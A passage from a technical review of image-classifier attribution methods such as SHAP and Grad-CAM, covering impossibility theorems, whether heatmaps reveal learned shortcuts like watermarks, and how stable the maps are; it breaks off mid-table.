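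The general proof works the same way. Bilodeau and colleagues choose any behaviour near the input and any attribution, then change the function farther from the input until its average over the baseline produces that attribution. Linearity lets them do this for one feature without disturbing the others. They can therefore build two models that get the same attribution but differ in exactly the respect the user wants to test, or two that behave identically near the input but get very different attributions.

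This is a worst-case result, and the problem might be less severe in trained classifiers than in the models used in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues offer evidence that it also occurs in less contrived cases. They studied a family of simple curves, axⁿ − x, where a is drawn at random from a normal distribution. They proved that, with a suitable baseline, the sign of the attribution at x = 1 fails to match the direction of the curve between 25 and 50 per cent of the time.

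They also trained convolutional networks on handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs, and changed single pixels by up to 10 per cent of their range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing when used to predict whether brightening a pixel would raise the output, or whether the output was unusually sensitive to that pixel. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME were no better on images, so the poor results weren't specific to SHAP. The test was also rather unfair to SHAP, which people mostly use on whole segments. The questions were about single pixels, but the SHAP values came from hiding groups of pixels to save computation.

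### Which questions the theorems cover

The theorems cover questions about limited changes to one or more features, such as whether the output is sensitive to a slightly fainter watermark on an X-ray. They don't cover models that are simple enough. For example, if the score is a weighted sum of the features, the attributions and the baseline are enough to calculate the weights. The proof also doesn't cover conditional SHAP, although Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for it.

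The theorems don't cover replacing a segment completely, because they need a feature that can take more than a few values, and a segment that SHAP either shows or hides has only two states. In the patch example, the attribution of 1 correctly gives the effect of changing the patch all the way to the baseline. With several segments, a segment's attribution may not match the effect of replacing it, as the ears example shows. Only the sum of the attributions is certain to match the effect of replacing all the segments.

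The theorems don't cover Grad-CAM either. It has no baseline, and its values generally don't add up to a difference in scores. In the networks that CAM can handle, they essentially do add up without the ReLU and the rescaling, but the score there is a linear function of the feature maps, which is the easy case. The theorems would apply only to the step from pixels to feature maps, and Grad-CAM gives no attributions for that step.

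An exempt method can still give bad answers. If the patch were the only cell of a feature map, Grad-CAM would give it 1 for the score t and 0 for min(2t, 1), which is right for slight dimming. But in the second case it would leave the patch blank, even though blacking the patch out would take the score from 1 to 0. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that questions about sensitivity can be answered perfectly from gradients if the change is small enough, but how small it must be depends on the model.

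### Asking the classifier directly

The obvious alternative is to make the change and run the classifier again. Bilodeau and colleagues worked out how reliable this is for detecting whether a feature matters within a distance δ of its present value. If the score never changes faster than L per unit, and the smallest effect worth finding is ε, then n runs at random values give no false alarms and a sensitivity of

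1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, changes in brightness of up to 0.05 and an effect of 0.01, five runs achieve a sensitivity of 92 per cent. The impossibility result still applies to SHAP when L is known, because the proof also works for models whose slopes are limited in this way.

The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features that vary independently. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90 per cent requires roughly 20,000 runs. Dimming the whole watermark evenly requires far fewer, since only one quantity varies, but it could miss an effect that depends on the pattern.

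Finding out how the classifier reacts when particular segments are hidden takes one extra run. For a picture with 196 patches, testing every patch alone takes 196 runs. Testing every pair, which is needed to find cases where the classifier can use either patch when the other is hidden, takes 19,110. Kernel SHAP already makes many such runs, then reduces them to one number per segment. Reporting the results of some of the runs, along with what replaced the hidden parts, would often be more useful.

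### Objections to the rule itself

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues argued in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) that Shapley values are a poor guide to the effect of changing a feature. In one example, the score is 2 − (x − 1)², and x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. At x = 1 the feature has a Shapley value of +2, which might lead someone to increase x, but the score is already at its maximum, so increasing x would lower it.

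In another example, the score is the product of independent features that average zero. Each feature's Shapley value is then an equal share of the score, however large or small the feature is. If the score is a × b, with a = 10 and b = 0.1, both features get 0.5. But raising a by 0.1 takes the score from 1 to 1.01, while raising b by 0.1 takes it to 2.

Their third objection is about what people want from an explanation. Suppose a beetle grows long wings only at certain temperatures, and only if it has at least one of two mutations. If it has both, the temperature was necessary but neither mutation was, and Kumar and colleagues draw on philosophical work suggesting that people therefore prefer the temperature as an explanation. Shapley values also rank the temperature first, giving it 2/3 and each mutation 1/6, but a reader can't tell from these values that the temperature was indispensable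 and the mutations were interchangeable. Treating the mutations as a single feature would change the split to 1/2 and 1/2, so the temperature would look less important although the biology was the same.

Defenders of Shapley values can reply that this asks too much of them. Merrick and Taly, whose work Kumar and colleagues discuss, interpret the values as explaining why an input got a different score from a chosen reference input. On that reading, +2 explains why the score is above average but doesn't show what increasing x would do. The reply seems right to me as a matter of definition, but it gives up on predicting how the classifier would react to a change, which is what many people hope to do with a heatmap. Kumar and colleagues add that each value averages many such contrasts, and it isn't clear that the average answers any question a person would ask.

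Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) raise a more radical objection in *Explainability is NOT a Game*. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose current values guarantee the prediction. Their example has four on/off features, and the output is 1 only if feature 1 is off and exactly one of the other three is on. When all four are off, the output is 0. Switching on feature 2, 3 or 4 changes it to 1, while switching on feature 1 leaves it at 0. Feature 1 is irrelevant by their definition, since the other three guarantee the output without it.

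Feature 1 nevertheless has the largest Shapley value, 0.172, against −0.120 for each of the others, because every input with an output of 1 has feature 1 off. Learning only that it is off doubles the average output from 3/16 to 3/8.

Marques-Silva and Huang then checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four on/off features. In 61.7 per cent of them, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one of the 16 possible inputs, but this happened in only about 10 per cent of all combinations of function and input. An irrelevant feature came first in about 0.2 per cent. These percentages can't be carried over to image classifiers, which are nothing like these functions. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such misrankings exist for any number of on/off features, and *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives examples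 with continuous models.

Later papers in the same line of research partly defend Shapley values. *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the flaws solely to the game and keeps Shapley's rule for dividing the winnings. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) had already proposed several replacement games. In the 2025 paper's game, a feature gets credit when fixing it along with a set of other features guarantees the prediction, but fixing the others alone doesn't. For the four-feature example, this gives 0 to feature 1 and 1/3 to each of the others, as the critics wanted.

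The new game still doesn't distinguish the two ear cases, because each ear gets 0.5 whether either one alone guarantees "cat" or both are required. It is also hard to apply to images, because it requires proof that the label would stay the same under every possible change to the remaining pixels. Marques-Silva and Huang acknowledge that the computation needed for such proofs is a drawback of their approach.

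### Simple classifiers and reliable zeros

In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it narrows the set of models that could have produced a prediction to a set less able to fit random labels. By this standard, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for trees of limited depth if the test uses enough data points. Gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general, but they are informative if they are bounded and change slowly.

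The SHAP results are about trees and tables of data, so they don't settle the question for image networks. They do suggest publishing a guarantee about the classifier along with the heatmap, for example that its gradients can't change abruptly. Switching to counterfactual explanations, which show a changed input that gets a different label, wouldn't remove the need for a guarantee. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proves that these are also uninformative for continuous functions without some guarantee of stability.

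Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) show in *The Attribution Impossibility* that the limits also apply when a classifier is retrained. If two features carry much the same information, the model from one training run may rely more on the first, and the model from another run more on the second. A fixed ranking that puts one feature above the other then cannot be faithful to both models. Averaging SHAP values over many runs gives a stable result, but it ties perfectly interchangeable features and no longer describes any particular classifier.

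Despite the impossibility theorems, SHAP values of zero can show that a function doesn't use a feature, provided they are also zero on unrealistic inputs. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) first constructed a function that depends on a feature whose SHAP value is zero for every input in the data. They chose the function's values on unrealistic inputs, which SHAP also evaluates, so that all the contributions cancel. They then proved that if a feature's SHAP value is zero for every recombination of the feature values in the data, the function doesn't use that feature on any of those recombinations. A similar guarantee holds for SHAP values close to zero, and for Kernel SHAP even when its estimates are inaccurate.

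For tables of data, shuffling each column separately produces the necessary recombinations. For photographs on a fixed grid, the equivalent would be to compute SHAP for patchwork pictures in which every patch comes from a different photograph. This could show that a classifier ignores the bottom left corner, but it would take a lot of computation. The theorem applies only to marginal values, and *Null importance* (2026) points out that what a zero means depends entirely on the game. The theorem also requires zeros across the whole collection of patchworks, so a blank corner in one photograph's heatmap doesn't show that the classifier ignores that corner.

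## Do the heatmaps expose a shortcut that a classifier has learned?

In the paper that introduced Grad-CAM, the heatmaps helped expose a classifier's reliance on gender. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a VGG-16 network to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 pictures of each from an image search engine. The network did well on further pictures from the search engine but got only 82 per cent right on a more balanced test set. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted people's faces and hair, and the network mislabelled several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. In the training pictures, 78 per cent of the doctors were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women. They added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the number of pictures per class the same. After retraining, accuracy rose to 90 per cent, and the new maps highlighted white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves.

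The rise in accuracy is good evidence that the gender imbalance in the training images had hurt the classifier, but it is weaker evidence that the heatmaps were right. Adding images of female doctors and male nurses would probably have helped even if the heatmaps had been wrong. The errors were also more direct evidence of gender bias than a highlighted face, and sorting them by the sex of the person pictured would have revealed the problem without any heatmap.

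The maps may have made the problem look worse than it was. On a test set with as many men as women in each class, a network that used only gender would get about 50 per cent right, so one that got 82 per cent must have used much other information too. Selvaraju and colleagues also read the maps themselves, so the case doesn't show whether someone else would have spotted the shortcut.

### Planting a shortcut

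In a stronger test, researchers create the shortcut by adding a feature to the training pictures so that it predicts the label. They then confirm that the trained classifier relies on the feature, which is harder than it sounds. Finally, they check whether a heatmap highlights the feature, or whether a person reading the heatmap identifies it.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues pasted birds onto a sky and dogs onto a bamboo forest. A small convolutional network trained on these pictures could tell empty skies from empty forests with 97 per cent accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds. The researchers compared the maps from 15 attribution methods with an ideal map that marked only the background. On a scale where 1 means identical, Kernel SHAP scored 0.58 and the best method 0.70.

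They also used a second ideal map, which weighted the background by the attributions that each method gave to an empty background. Kernel SHAP scored 0.78, the lowest of the 15 methods, but the researchers counted all the scores as evidence that the methods had found the shortcut. VarGrad scored 0.98 against this map but 0.075 against the first, so the results depend a lot on the choice of ideal map.

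In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) raised a more basic objection. They found that a network trained on the same data could also reach high accuracy from the animals alone. If a network has learned both cues, a map that marks the dog isn't necessarily wrong.

To solve this, they made the rest of the picture useless for predicting the label. They took photographs of two similar bird species, gave each photograph one of two labels at random, and added a feature to every picture with one of the labels. The feature was a watermark, a stripe of noise, a stripe of shifted colours, a dimmed centre or blurred surroundings. A classifier that ignored it would be right about half the time. Of 100 ResNet-34 networks, 70 got more than 95 per cent of the test pictures right, which is practically impossible without using the added feature.

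A correct map for these networks should put nearly all its attribution in the area where the feature can appear, even in pictures without the feature, because a missing watermark is evidence for the other label. None of the five methods tested, which included Grad-CAM and Gradient SHAP, did this consistently. Gradient SHAP did best, with an average of 69 per cent of its attribution in areas that covered 40 per cent of the picture. A random map would have put 40 per cent there. On average, a pixel in the right area therefore got roughly 3.3 times as much attribution as an irrelevant pixel elsewhere.

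The methods often detected a watermark better than its absence. Gradient SHAP also gave more attribution to watermarks in larger print, which is a drawback because people need the most help with shortcuts that are hard to see. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing any method before using it on a real classifier, by training a network that has to use a known feature and checking whether the method finds it.

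### When the analyst already suspects the shortcut

An analyst who suspects a particular shortcut can look at heatmaps of pictures that contain it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. One of their shortcuts was a small hospital tag that appeared only on training pictures of one class, such as the hands of children before puberty.

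To find out whether a classifier relied on the tag, they added it to pictures that the classifier had assigned to other classes. If more than 85 per cent of these switched to the tagged class, they counted the classifier as relying on the tag. If fewer than 10 per cent did, they counted it as clean. They then measured how closely each heatmap matched an ideal map that marked only the tag. They tested four gradient-based methods, but not Grad-CAM or SHAP. These are the results for plain gradients:

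| Pictures with the tag | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier relies on the tag | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Classifier is clean | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |

The first row shows that the maps marked the tag when the classifier relied on it. But they marked it almost as strongly when the classifier was clean, and for dogs slightly more strongly. Some of the maps' similarity to the ideal map may come from large blank areas in both. Even so, an analyst who already suspected the tag could easily have blamed a clean classifier.

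Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, found the same problem with Gradient SHAP. They trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs in three settings. A translucent watermark appeared on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats in the first setting, on half of each in the second, and on no images in the third. Networks from the first setting clearly used the watermark. They ranked a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat 92 per cent of the time, but only 79 per cent of the time when the watermark was equally common on both.

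In all three settings, a watermark in the test picture roughly doubled the attribution its area received. In a comparison of the first two settings, the watermark's presence explained 68 per cent of the variation in Gradient SHAP's attributions to that area, and whether the watermark had predicted the label in training explained 2 per cent.

Gradient SHAP has a partial defence. Networks from the third setting had no watermarks in their training images, but watermarks still affected their output. Their ranking score fell from 90 to 85 per cent when most of the dogs and few of the cats had one. A map that marks the watermark can therefore be faithful to such a network without revealing a shortcut. Clark and colleagues also ignored the signs of the attributions, which might have shown whether the watermark counted towards "dog" or against it.

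In another experiment, which is harder to explain away, they repeated the study with the brightness scale reversed, so that 0 stood for white and 1 for black. The networks performed just as well, but Gradient SHAP now gave the watermarked area less attribution than the same area without a watermark. This is probably because Gradient SHAP multiplies each gradient by the difference between the picture and a reference. If the reference is all zeros, a white watermark differs from it greatly on the normal scale but hardly at all on the reversed one.

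The study did not include Grad-CAM, which multiplies by the values in the feature maps rather than by pixel values. The sharp edges of a watermark could well make the feature-map values high.

An analyst who suspects a specific shortcut can skip the heatmap and test the classifier for it directly, as Adebayo and colleagues did when they added the tag.

### When nobody suspects it

A heatmap can reveal an unsuspected tag only if the analyst looks at a picture that has one. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (Hinns and Martens, 2025) describes a well-known case in which a photographer's watermark appeared on about 20 per cent of the horse pictures in the PASCAL VOC training set. Someone who looked at ten random horse pictures would have an 11 per cent chance of seeing no watermark. If only 1 per cent of the pictures had the watermark, that chance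 would be 90 per cent.

In a 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues simulated an analyst who sees only pictures without the tag. They compared the maps of a classifier that relied on the tag with those of a clean one. For hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.37 with plain gradients and 0.75 with Guided Backpropagation. By the researchers' rule of thumb, 0.37 is weak, so the plain gradient maps did differ. But an analyst usually has no clean classifier for comparison, and no map can highlight a tag that isn't in the picture. The researchers concluded that the methods could not reliably reveal an unknown shortcut. A reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), proposes a different way to measure whether explanations reveal shortcuts and argues that some methods may work.

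The 2022 study also tested the explanations on 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. They rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned some of them about possible shortcuts and told the others nothing. These are the median ratings for a classifier that relied on a shortcut:

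| What participants saw | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

Heatmaps made people doubt the classifier more, but not enough to reject it, and the warning didn't lower their median rating. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the classifier. TCAV measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that the user defines with example pictures, so it can test for a tag only if someone thinks to check for tags.

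Participants did a little better in an earlier study, in which Adebayo and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. With three kinds of gradient-based heatmap, the median ratings were 2, 2 and 3 for a classifier that relied on backgrounds, compared with 4, 4 and 3 for a sound one. Most participants noticed that the heatmap did not highlight the part they expected, yet some still recommended the classifier. They rejected classifiers trained on wrong labels much more firmly, but mainly because they could see that the predictions were wrong. A classifier that has learned a shortcut often gives the right answer, so people don't get that warning. Neither study showed participants Grad-CAM or SHAP.

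Medical classifiers do learn shortcuts that nobody planted. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reported in 2021 that classifiers for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays had learned such shortcuts. Hinns and Martens cite this study among several cases in which medical classifiers relied on quirks of the data instead of signs of disease, and Clark and colleagues list it among the studies that used attributions to look for shortcuts. We can't tell from these cases how many shortcuts the maps missed, because nobody has a complete list of the shortcuts the classifiers learned.

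### Shortcuts without a location

Some shortcuts affect the whole picture, such as a colour tint, a change in brightness or a fine texture. Heatmaps are poorly suited to exposing these shortcuts, because they show where the evidence is and this evidence is spread across the whole image.

Suppose a photograph of a cat has a yellow tint, and SHAP divides it into 196 patches. The tint adds up to 0.8 to the "cat" score, in proportion to the number of tinted patches that are visible. Four patches that show the ears add another 0.05 each. Each patch gets 0.8/196, or about 0.004, for the tint, so each ear patch gets about 0.054 in total. After the software rescales the colours, the ears are bright red and everything else has the colour for zero, although the tint accounts for four fifths of the score. Grad-CAM has a similar weakness, because rescaling removes whatever all the cells have in common.

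If SHAP's baseline fills removed patches with the picture's average colour, the patches keep the yellow tint, so the attributions can omit it completely. A blurred baseline can also hide a shortcut that consists of blur.

A blur is hard to find with heatmaps even when it is confined to the background. Adebayo and colleagues also trained classifiers on pictures in which a blurred background indicated one class. The similarity between the plain gradient maps and the ideal map was only 0.21 for hands, 0.13 for knees and 0.29 for dogs. Blurring removes edges, so a method that responds to edges has little to highlight in the background. Even if a map did highlight it, a viewer would probably think that the classifier had recognised the scenery rather than the blur.

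Clark and colleagues tried to get round the problem by measuring which property of the pixels received the attribution, rather than which place. They darkened half of the animal pictures in a training set and lightened half of the vehicle pictures. Networks trained on these pictures ranked them correctly 97 per cent of the time, but only 64 per cent of the time when lightness no longer predicted the class. The researchers then calculated how much of the attribution went to lightness rather than to hue and saturation. With Gradient SHAP, this share depended mostly on how light the test picture was, and it followed much the same pattern in networks trained on pictures in which lightness did not predict the class.

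Such a shortcut is easier to find by changing the tint or brightness of whole pictures and recording the classifier's scores, but someone has to think of trying this.

### Summaries over many images

One reply to these results is that people should not judge a classifier from a few heatmaps. Lapuschkin and colleagues found the horse watermark in 2019 with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score back through the network layer by layer. They also developed a technique that groups similar maps so that an analyst can look for unusual groups. Hinns and Martens point out that it groups maps mainly by position, so the maps for a watermark that appears in different corners would probably be split among several groups.

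Their own method instead summarises the maps by named part. A segmentation model finds parts such as "eyes", "mane" and "hooves" in each picture, and the software calculates the average attribution of each part, then combines these results over all the pictures. One version averages only over the pictures in which a part appears, so that a rare watermark doesn't get a low score just because most pictures lack it.

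Hinns and Martens tested this by putting watermarks in random corners of zebra pictures and training networks to tell zebras from horses. The watermark stood out in the summaries once about 15 per cent of the zebras in the training set had one. The problem was less obvious from accuracy, which differed by only 3.6 percentage points between watermarked and clean test sets when 25 per cent of the training zebras had watermarks. The gap reached 50 points at the highest proportions, because the networks had learned only the watermark.

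Every network received the same watermarked test pictures, so the watermark's rising rank must have come from what the networks had learned and not just from how much it stood out. This result supports heatmaps more than the study by Clark and colleagues does, although the maps came from LRP and not from Grad-CAM or SHAP. But Hinns and Martens had put "watermark" on the list of 12 parts that they gave the segmentation model to look for, so their study didn't test whether heatmaps can expose a shortcut that nobody suspects.

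Their second experiment was closer to a real search for a shortcut. They used photographs of actions, and nearly all the training pictures of climbing showed a rock wall, while nearly all those of fishing showed water. Anyone listing the contents of such pictures would include the rock and the water, even without suspecting that a network relied on them. The researchers made summaries for climbing, diving and fishing for each of two networks, one trained on these pictures and the other also trained on pictures of the actions in other settings. The person ranked first in only one of the six summaries. The second network gave the person more weight, as it should, but still relied heavily on the backgrounds.

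Summaries reduce random errors in the maps but not errors that all the maps share. Clark and colleagues used singular value decomposition to extract the strongest common pattern from the maps of all their watermarked test pictures. With Gradient SHAP and the four other methods, the watermark was clearly visible in that pattern for every group of networks, including those trained without watermarked pictures.

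## How stable are the heatmaps?

Averaging over many pictures removes random variation between heatmaps, but most people look at one heatmap at a time. A second map of the same husky can differ from the first for three reasons. The photographer may take another shot, slightly darker or tilted, which the classifier still labels "husky". Someone may run SHAP again on the same file and draw different random coalitions. Or the developers may retrain the classifier and get different weights with the same accuracy.

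If two SHAP runs on the same picture and classifier give different heatmaps, the difference must be an error. Other changes in a heatmap may not be errors. The classifier may rely more on the ears in a darker photograph, or use different evidence after it is retrained, and a faithful heatmap should then change too.

### Measuring the change

The local Lipschitz measure looks for the worst case among small changes to a picture. If E(x) is the list of attributions for picture x, the measure is

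L(x) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ‖E(x + δ) − E(x)‖ / ‖δ‖

where δ is the change to the pixels, ε is the largest change allowed and ‖ ‖ is Euclidean length. Suppose a class score rises at a rate of 1 as a pixel brightens to 0.5, and at a rate of 3 after that. At a brightness of 0.499, an increase of 0.002 takes the gradient from 1 to 3, so the ratio is 1,000, although the score rises by only 0.004. SHAP with a black baseline would change by the same 0.004, a ratio of 2. With a fixed baseline, exact Shapley values can't jump unless the classifier's score jumps for some partly hidden version of the picture.

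How steady a gradient map is therefore depends partly on the classifier. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* proves this for a one-layer network with the score H(w·x), where the gradient changes by at most

max|H″| · ‖w‖² · ‖x′ − x‖

between pictures x and x′. The less the function H curves, the steadier the map. The paper also trained networks to resist deliberately altered pictures, which made their gradient maps steadier under noise. But the maps then changed more relative to how much the class scores changed.

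Other measures compare two given maps. Rank correlation checks whether they put all the pixels in the same order. Top-k overlap divides the number of pixels that are in the top k of both maps by the number in the top k of either. Two maps can agree on one of these measures and disagree on the other, as these maps of ten segments do:

| Map | Attributions of the ten segments | Rank correlation with A | Overlap of the top two with A |
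|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 8, 7, 10, 9, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.90 | 0 |
| C | 10, 9, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | −0.02 | 1 |

A viewer who looks only at the reddest segments would think that C gives the same explanation as A and that B gives a different one.

Structural similarity, or SSIM, slides a small window over both maps and averages the following quantity over all positions:

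(2μ₁μ₂ + c₁)(2σ₁₂ + c₂) / [(μ₁² + μ₂² + c₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + c₂)]

μ₁ and μ₂ are the two maps' average values in the window, σ₁² and σ₂² are their variances, and σ₁₂ is their covariance. The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero. Where both maps are blank, the formula gives 1. Suppose two 224 × 224-pixel maps are blank except for a red 20 × 20-pixel square, which is in a different corner of each map. With an 11 × 11-pixel window, their SSIM is at least 0.96, although their rank correlation is about zero and their top-100 overlap is zero.

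### Slightly altered pictures

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, or FASS, combined the last three measures in a benchmark. They tested four attribution methods on ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, ConvNeXt-Tiny and ViT-B/16, using pictures from ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and COCO. They altered each picture in five ways:

- rotating it by 15 degrees
- shifting it sideways by 20 pixels
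- making it 50 per cent brighter
- adding random noise
- compressing it heavily as a JPEG

They compared the maps only if the classifier's top class stayed the same, since a map should change when the label does. The composite score is the average of SSIM, top-100 overlap and rank correlation, with the correlation rescaled to run from 0 to 1. These are the ImageNet results:

| Method | SSIM | Rank correlation (rescaled) | Top-100 overlap | Composite |
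|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.966 | 0.314 | 0.722 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.706 | 0.603 | 0.060 | 0.457 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.681 | 0.570 | 0.037 | 0.429 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.582 | 0.072 | 0.332 |

The rescaling makes the weaker methods look more stable, because two unrelated maps get a rank correlation of 0.5 instead of 0. Without it, Gradient SHAP's 0.570 would be 0.14, and Grad-CAM's 0.966 would be 0.93.

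Grad-CAM came first on all three datasets with all four networks. Part of its lead probably comes from its coarse grid, as Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar acknowledge. On ResNet-50, a Grad-CAM map consists of 49 numbers spread smoothly over the picture, while Gradient SHAP gives every pixel its own values. A fairer comparison would first average Gradient SHAP over blocks of 32 × 32 pixels. If the errors of neighbouring pixels were independent, averaging would shrink them by a factor of 32.

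The comparison is also unfair to detailed maps when the image is rotated or shifted, because the benchmark doesn't realign the second map with the first. After a 15-degree rotation, an ear 80 pixels from the centre is about 21 pixels from where it was. A detailed map that correctly highlights the ear in both images then loses most of its top-100 overlap, while a program that always highlights the same disc in the corner would score perfectly. Grad-CAM loses less overlap because 21 pixels is less than the width of one of its cells.

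Noise moves nothing, so it allows a cleaner comparison. The supplement to *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* lists a composite score for each network and each alteration, from which these ImageNet averages follow:

| Method | Published composite | All five alterations | Rotation only | Noise only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.722 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.457 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
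| Gradient SHAP | 0.429 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| LIME | 0.332 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.50 |

Grad-CAM still clearly outperforms the other methods under noise. But the second column should match the first, and it doesn't for any method. In the main paper, Grad-CAM's ImageNet scores range from 0.790 for the worst network to 0.829 for the best, so the average can't be 0.722.

The figures for how many predictions survived the alterations don't agree either. One table averages them by type of alteration and another by dataset. Both cover the same combinations, so their overall averages should match, but the first table's is about 13 per cent and the second's about 35. The supplement explains some of the gap. In the second table, the 63.3 per cent for ImageNet covers only rotation and noise, and the figure for all five alterations is about 25 per cent. In the first, the 30.9 per cent for rotation counts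 ImageNet as zero, and would otherwise be about 49 per cent. The paper also reports that every condition kept at least 553 pairs of pictures, but several kept less than 0.1 per cent of 40,000, or fewer than 40.

Those very low survival rates are suspicious. Shifting, brightening or compressing an ImageNet picture supposedly changed the predicted label more than 99.9 per cent of the time for all four networks, while strong noise left over 70 per cent of labels unchanged. Such networks usually train on randomly cropped photographs, so a shift of 20 pixels should rarely change the label. A fault in the test seems more likely. The version that Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar presented at a computer vision workshop has the same tables. The ranking of the four methods looks sound because it holds for rotation and noise separately, although integrated gradients and Gradient SHAP are almost level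 under rotation. The exact scores are not reliable.

The benchmark tests only one version of SHAP, Gradient SHAP, so we can conclude little from it about SHAP as a whole. Kernel SHAP on segments works more like LIME, which came last. But LIME's low score probably reflects its random sampling as well as the changes to the pictures. Two runs on the same unaltered picture would also differ, and the benchmark doesn't report a control for this. Käsbohrer, Mair and Jiang (2026), in *Assessing Explanation Fragility of SHAP using Counterfactuals*, studied how SHAP values shift between similar inputs, but only for tabular data.

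Requiring only that the top class stay the same is also a loose condition. If the probability of "husky" falls from 95 to 40 per cent but it still comes first, the classifier has reacted strongly and the heatmap should probably change too. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) criticise existing tests for largely ignoring such differences in output and propose a new definition of similar inputs. Someone may also deliberately alter a picture so that its heatmap misleads viewers while the prediction stays the same.

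### Running SHAP twice

Grad-CAM uses no random sampling, so a second run on the same picture gives the same map, apart from rounding. Kernel SHAP fits its values to a random sample of coalitions, and the values depend on which coalitions are in the sample. This is because segments interact, so the sums of the fitted values don't match the classifier's scores for many coalitions. If every segment contributed independently, Kernel SHAP would recover the exact values from about as many suitable coalitions as there are segments.

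The typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples. In the earlier dog example, the head adds 0.4 to the score in half of the orderings and 0.6 in the other half. These gains have a standard deviation of 0.1, so the typical error of permutation sampling after n independent orderings is 0.1/√n, which is 0.02 for 25 orderings and 0.01 for 100. Kernel SHAP's random error falls at about the same rate once there are many more coalitions than segments. Halving the error takes four times as many runs of the classifier, and reducing it to a tenth takes 100 times as many.

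A picture divided into many small patches needs many runs of the classifier because each patch's value is small. Suppose 196 patches share a score of 0.8, or about 0.004 each, and a patch's gains have a standard deviation of 0.02. Reducing the error to 0.001 then takes (0.02/0.001)² = 400 orderings, or about 80,000 runs. This is the same order of magnitude as the 100,000 samples that Covert and colleagues found Kernel SHAP needed for a vision transformer. With 1,000 runs, the error would be about 0.009, twice the value of a typical patch. A patch worth 0.05 would still stand out, but the order of the fainter patches would be mostly noise.

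Larger segments require fewer runs. With the same picture split into about 50 segments, reaching the same relative precision would take roughly 5,000 to 20,000 runs, depending on how strongly the gains of the merged patches are correlated. The 1,024 coalitions used in some published comparisons are therefore probably enough to find the strongest segments but not to rank the rest.

LIME has the same difficulty. Re Depaolini and Hasson divided each picture into up to 150 segments and gave LIME 1,200 masked copies of it, which is as few as eight copies per segment. Some of the disagreement they found between LIME maps may have come from sampling error rather than from differences between networks.

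Users can check their own budget by running the estimator twice with different random seeds. If the two maps have an ordinary correlation of r, then using k times as many samples should raise it to about

r_k = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

A correlation of 0.5 would rise to 0.8 with four times as many samples and to 0.94 with 16 times as many. Fixing the seed makes every run produce the same map, but it doesn't reduce the sampling error in that map.

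### Retraining the classifier

Arun, Gaw and colleagues tested eight attribution methods on chest X-rays in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020; published in a radiology journal in 2021). They trained InceptionV3 twice to detect a collapsed lung and twice to detect pneumonia. The two networks in each pair were about equally good. The collapsed-lung networks ranked a random diseased X-ray above a random healthy one 89 and 91 per cent of the time, and both pneumonia networks did so about 94 per cent of the time.

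The researchers counted a method as repeatable if the maps from the two networks had an average SSIM above 0.5. Grad-CAM met this threshold for pneumonia but not for collapsed lungs. They did not test SHAP.

The threshold of 0.5 is just the midpoint of the scale. The study's supplement gives a better comparison, the average SSIM between maps that one network produced for randomly chosen pairs of X-rays. For Grad-CAM, this average was 0.435 for collapsed lungs and 0.542 for pneumonia. Grad-CAM maps of two different patients could therefore pass the pneumonia test, so passing it is weak evidence that Grad-CAM is stable.

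The same comparison puts other results in a different light:

| Method and condition | Same X-ray, two trained networks | Different X-rays, one network |
|---|---|---|
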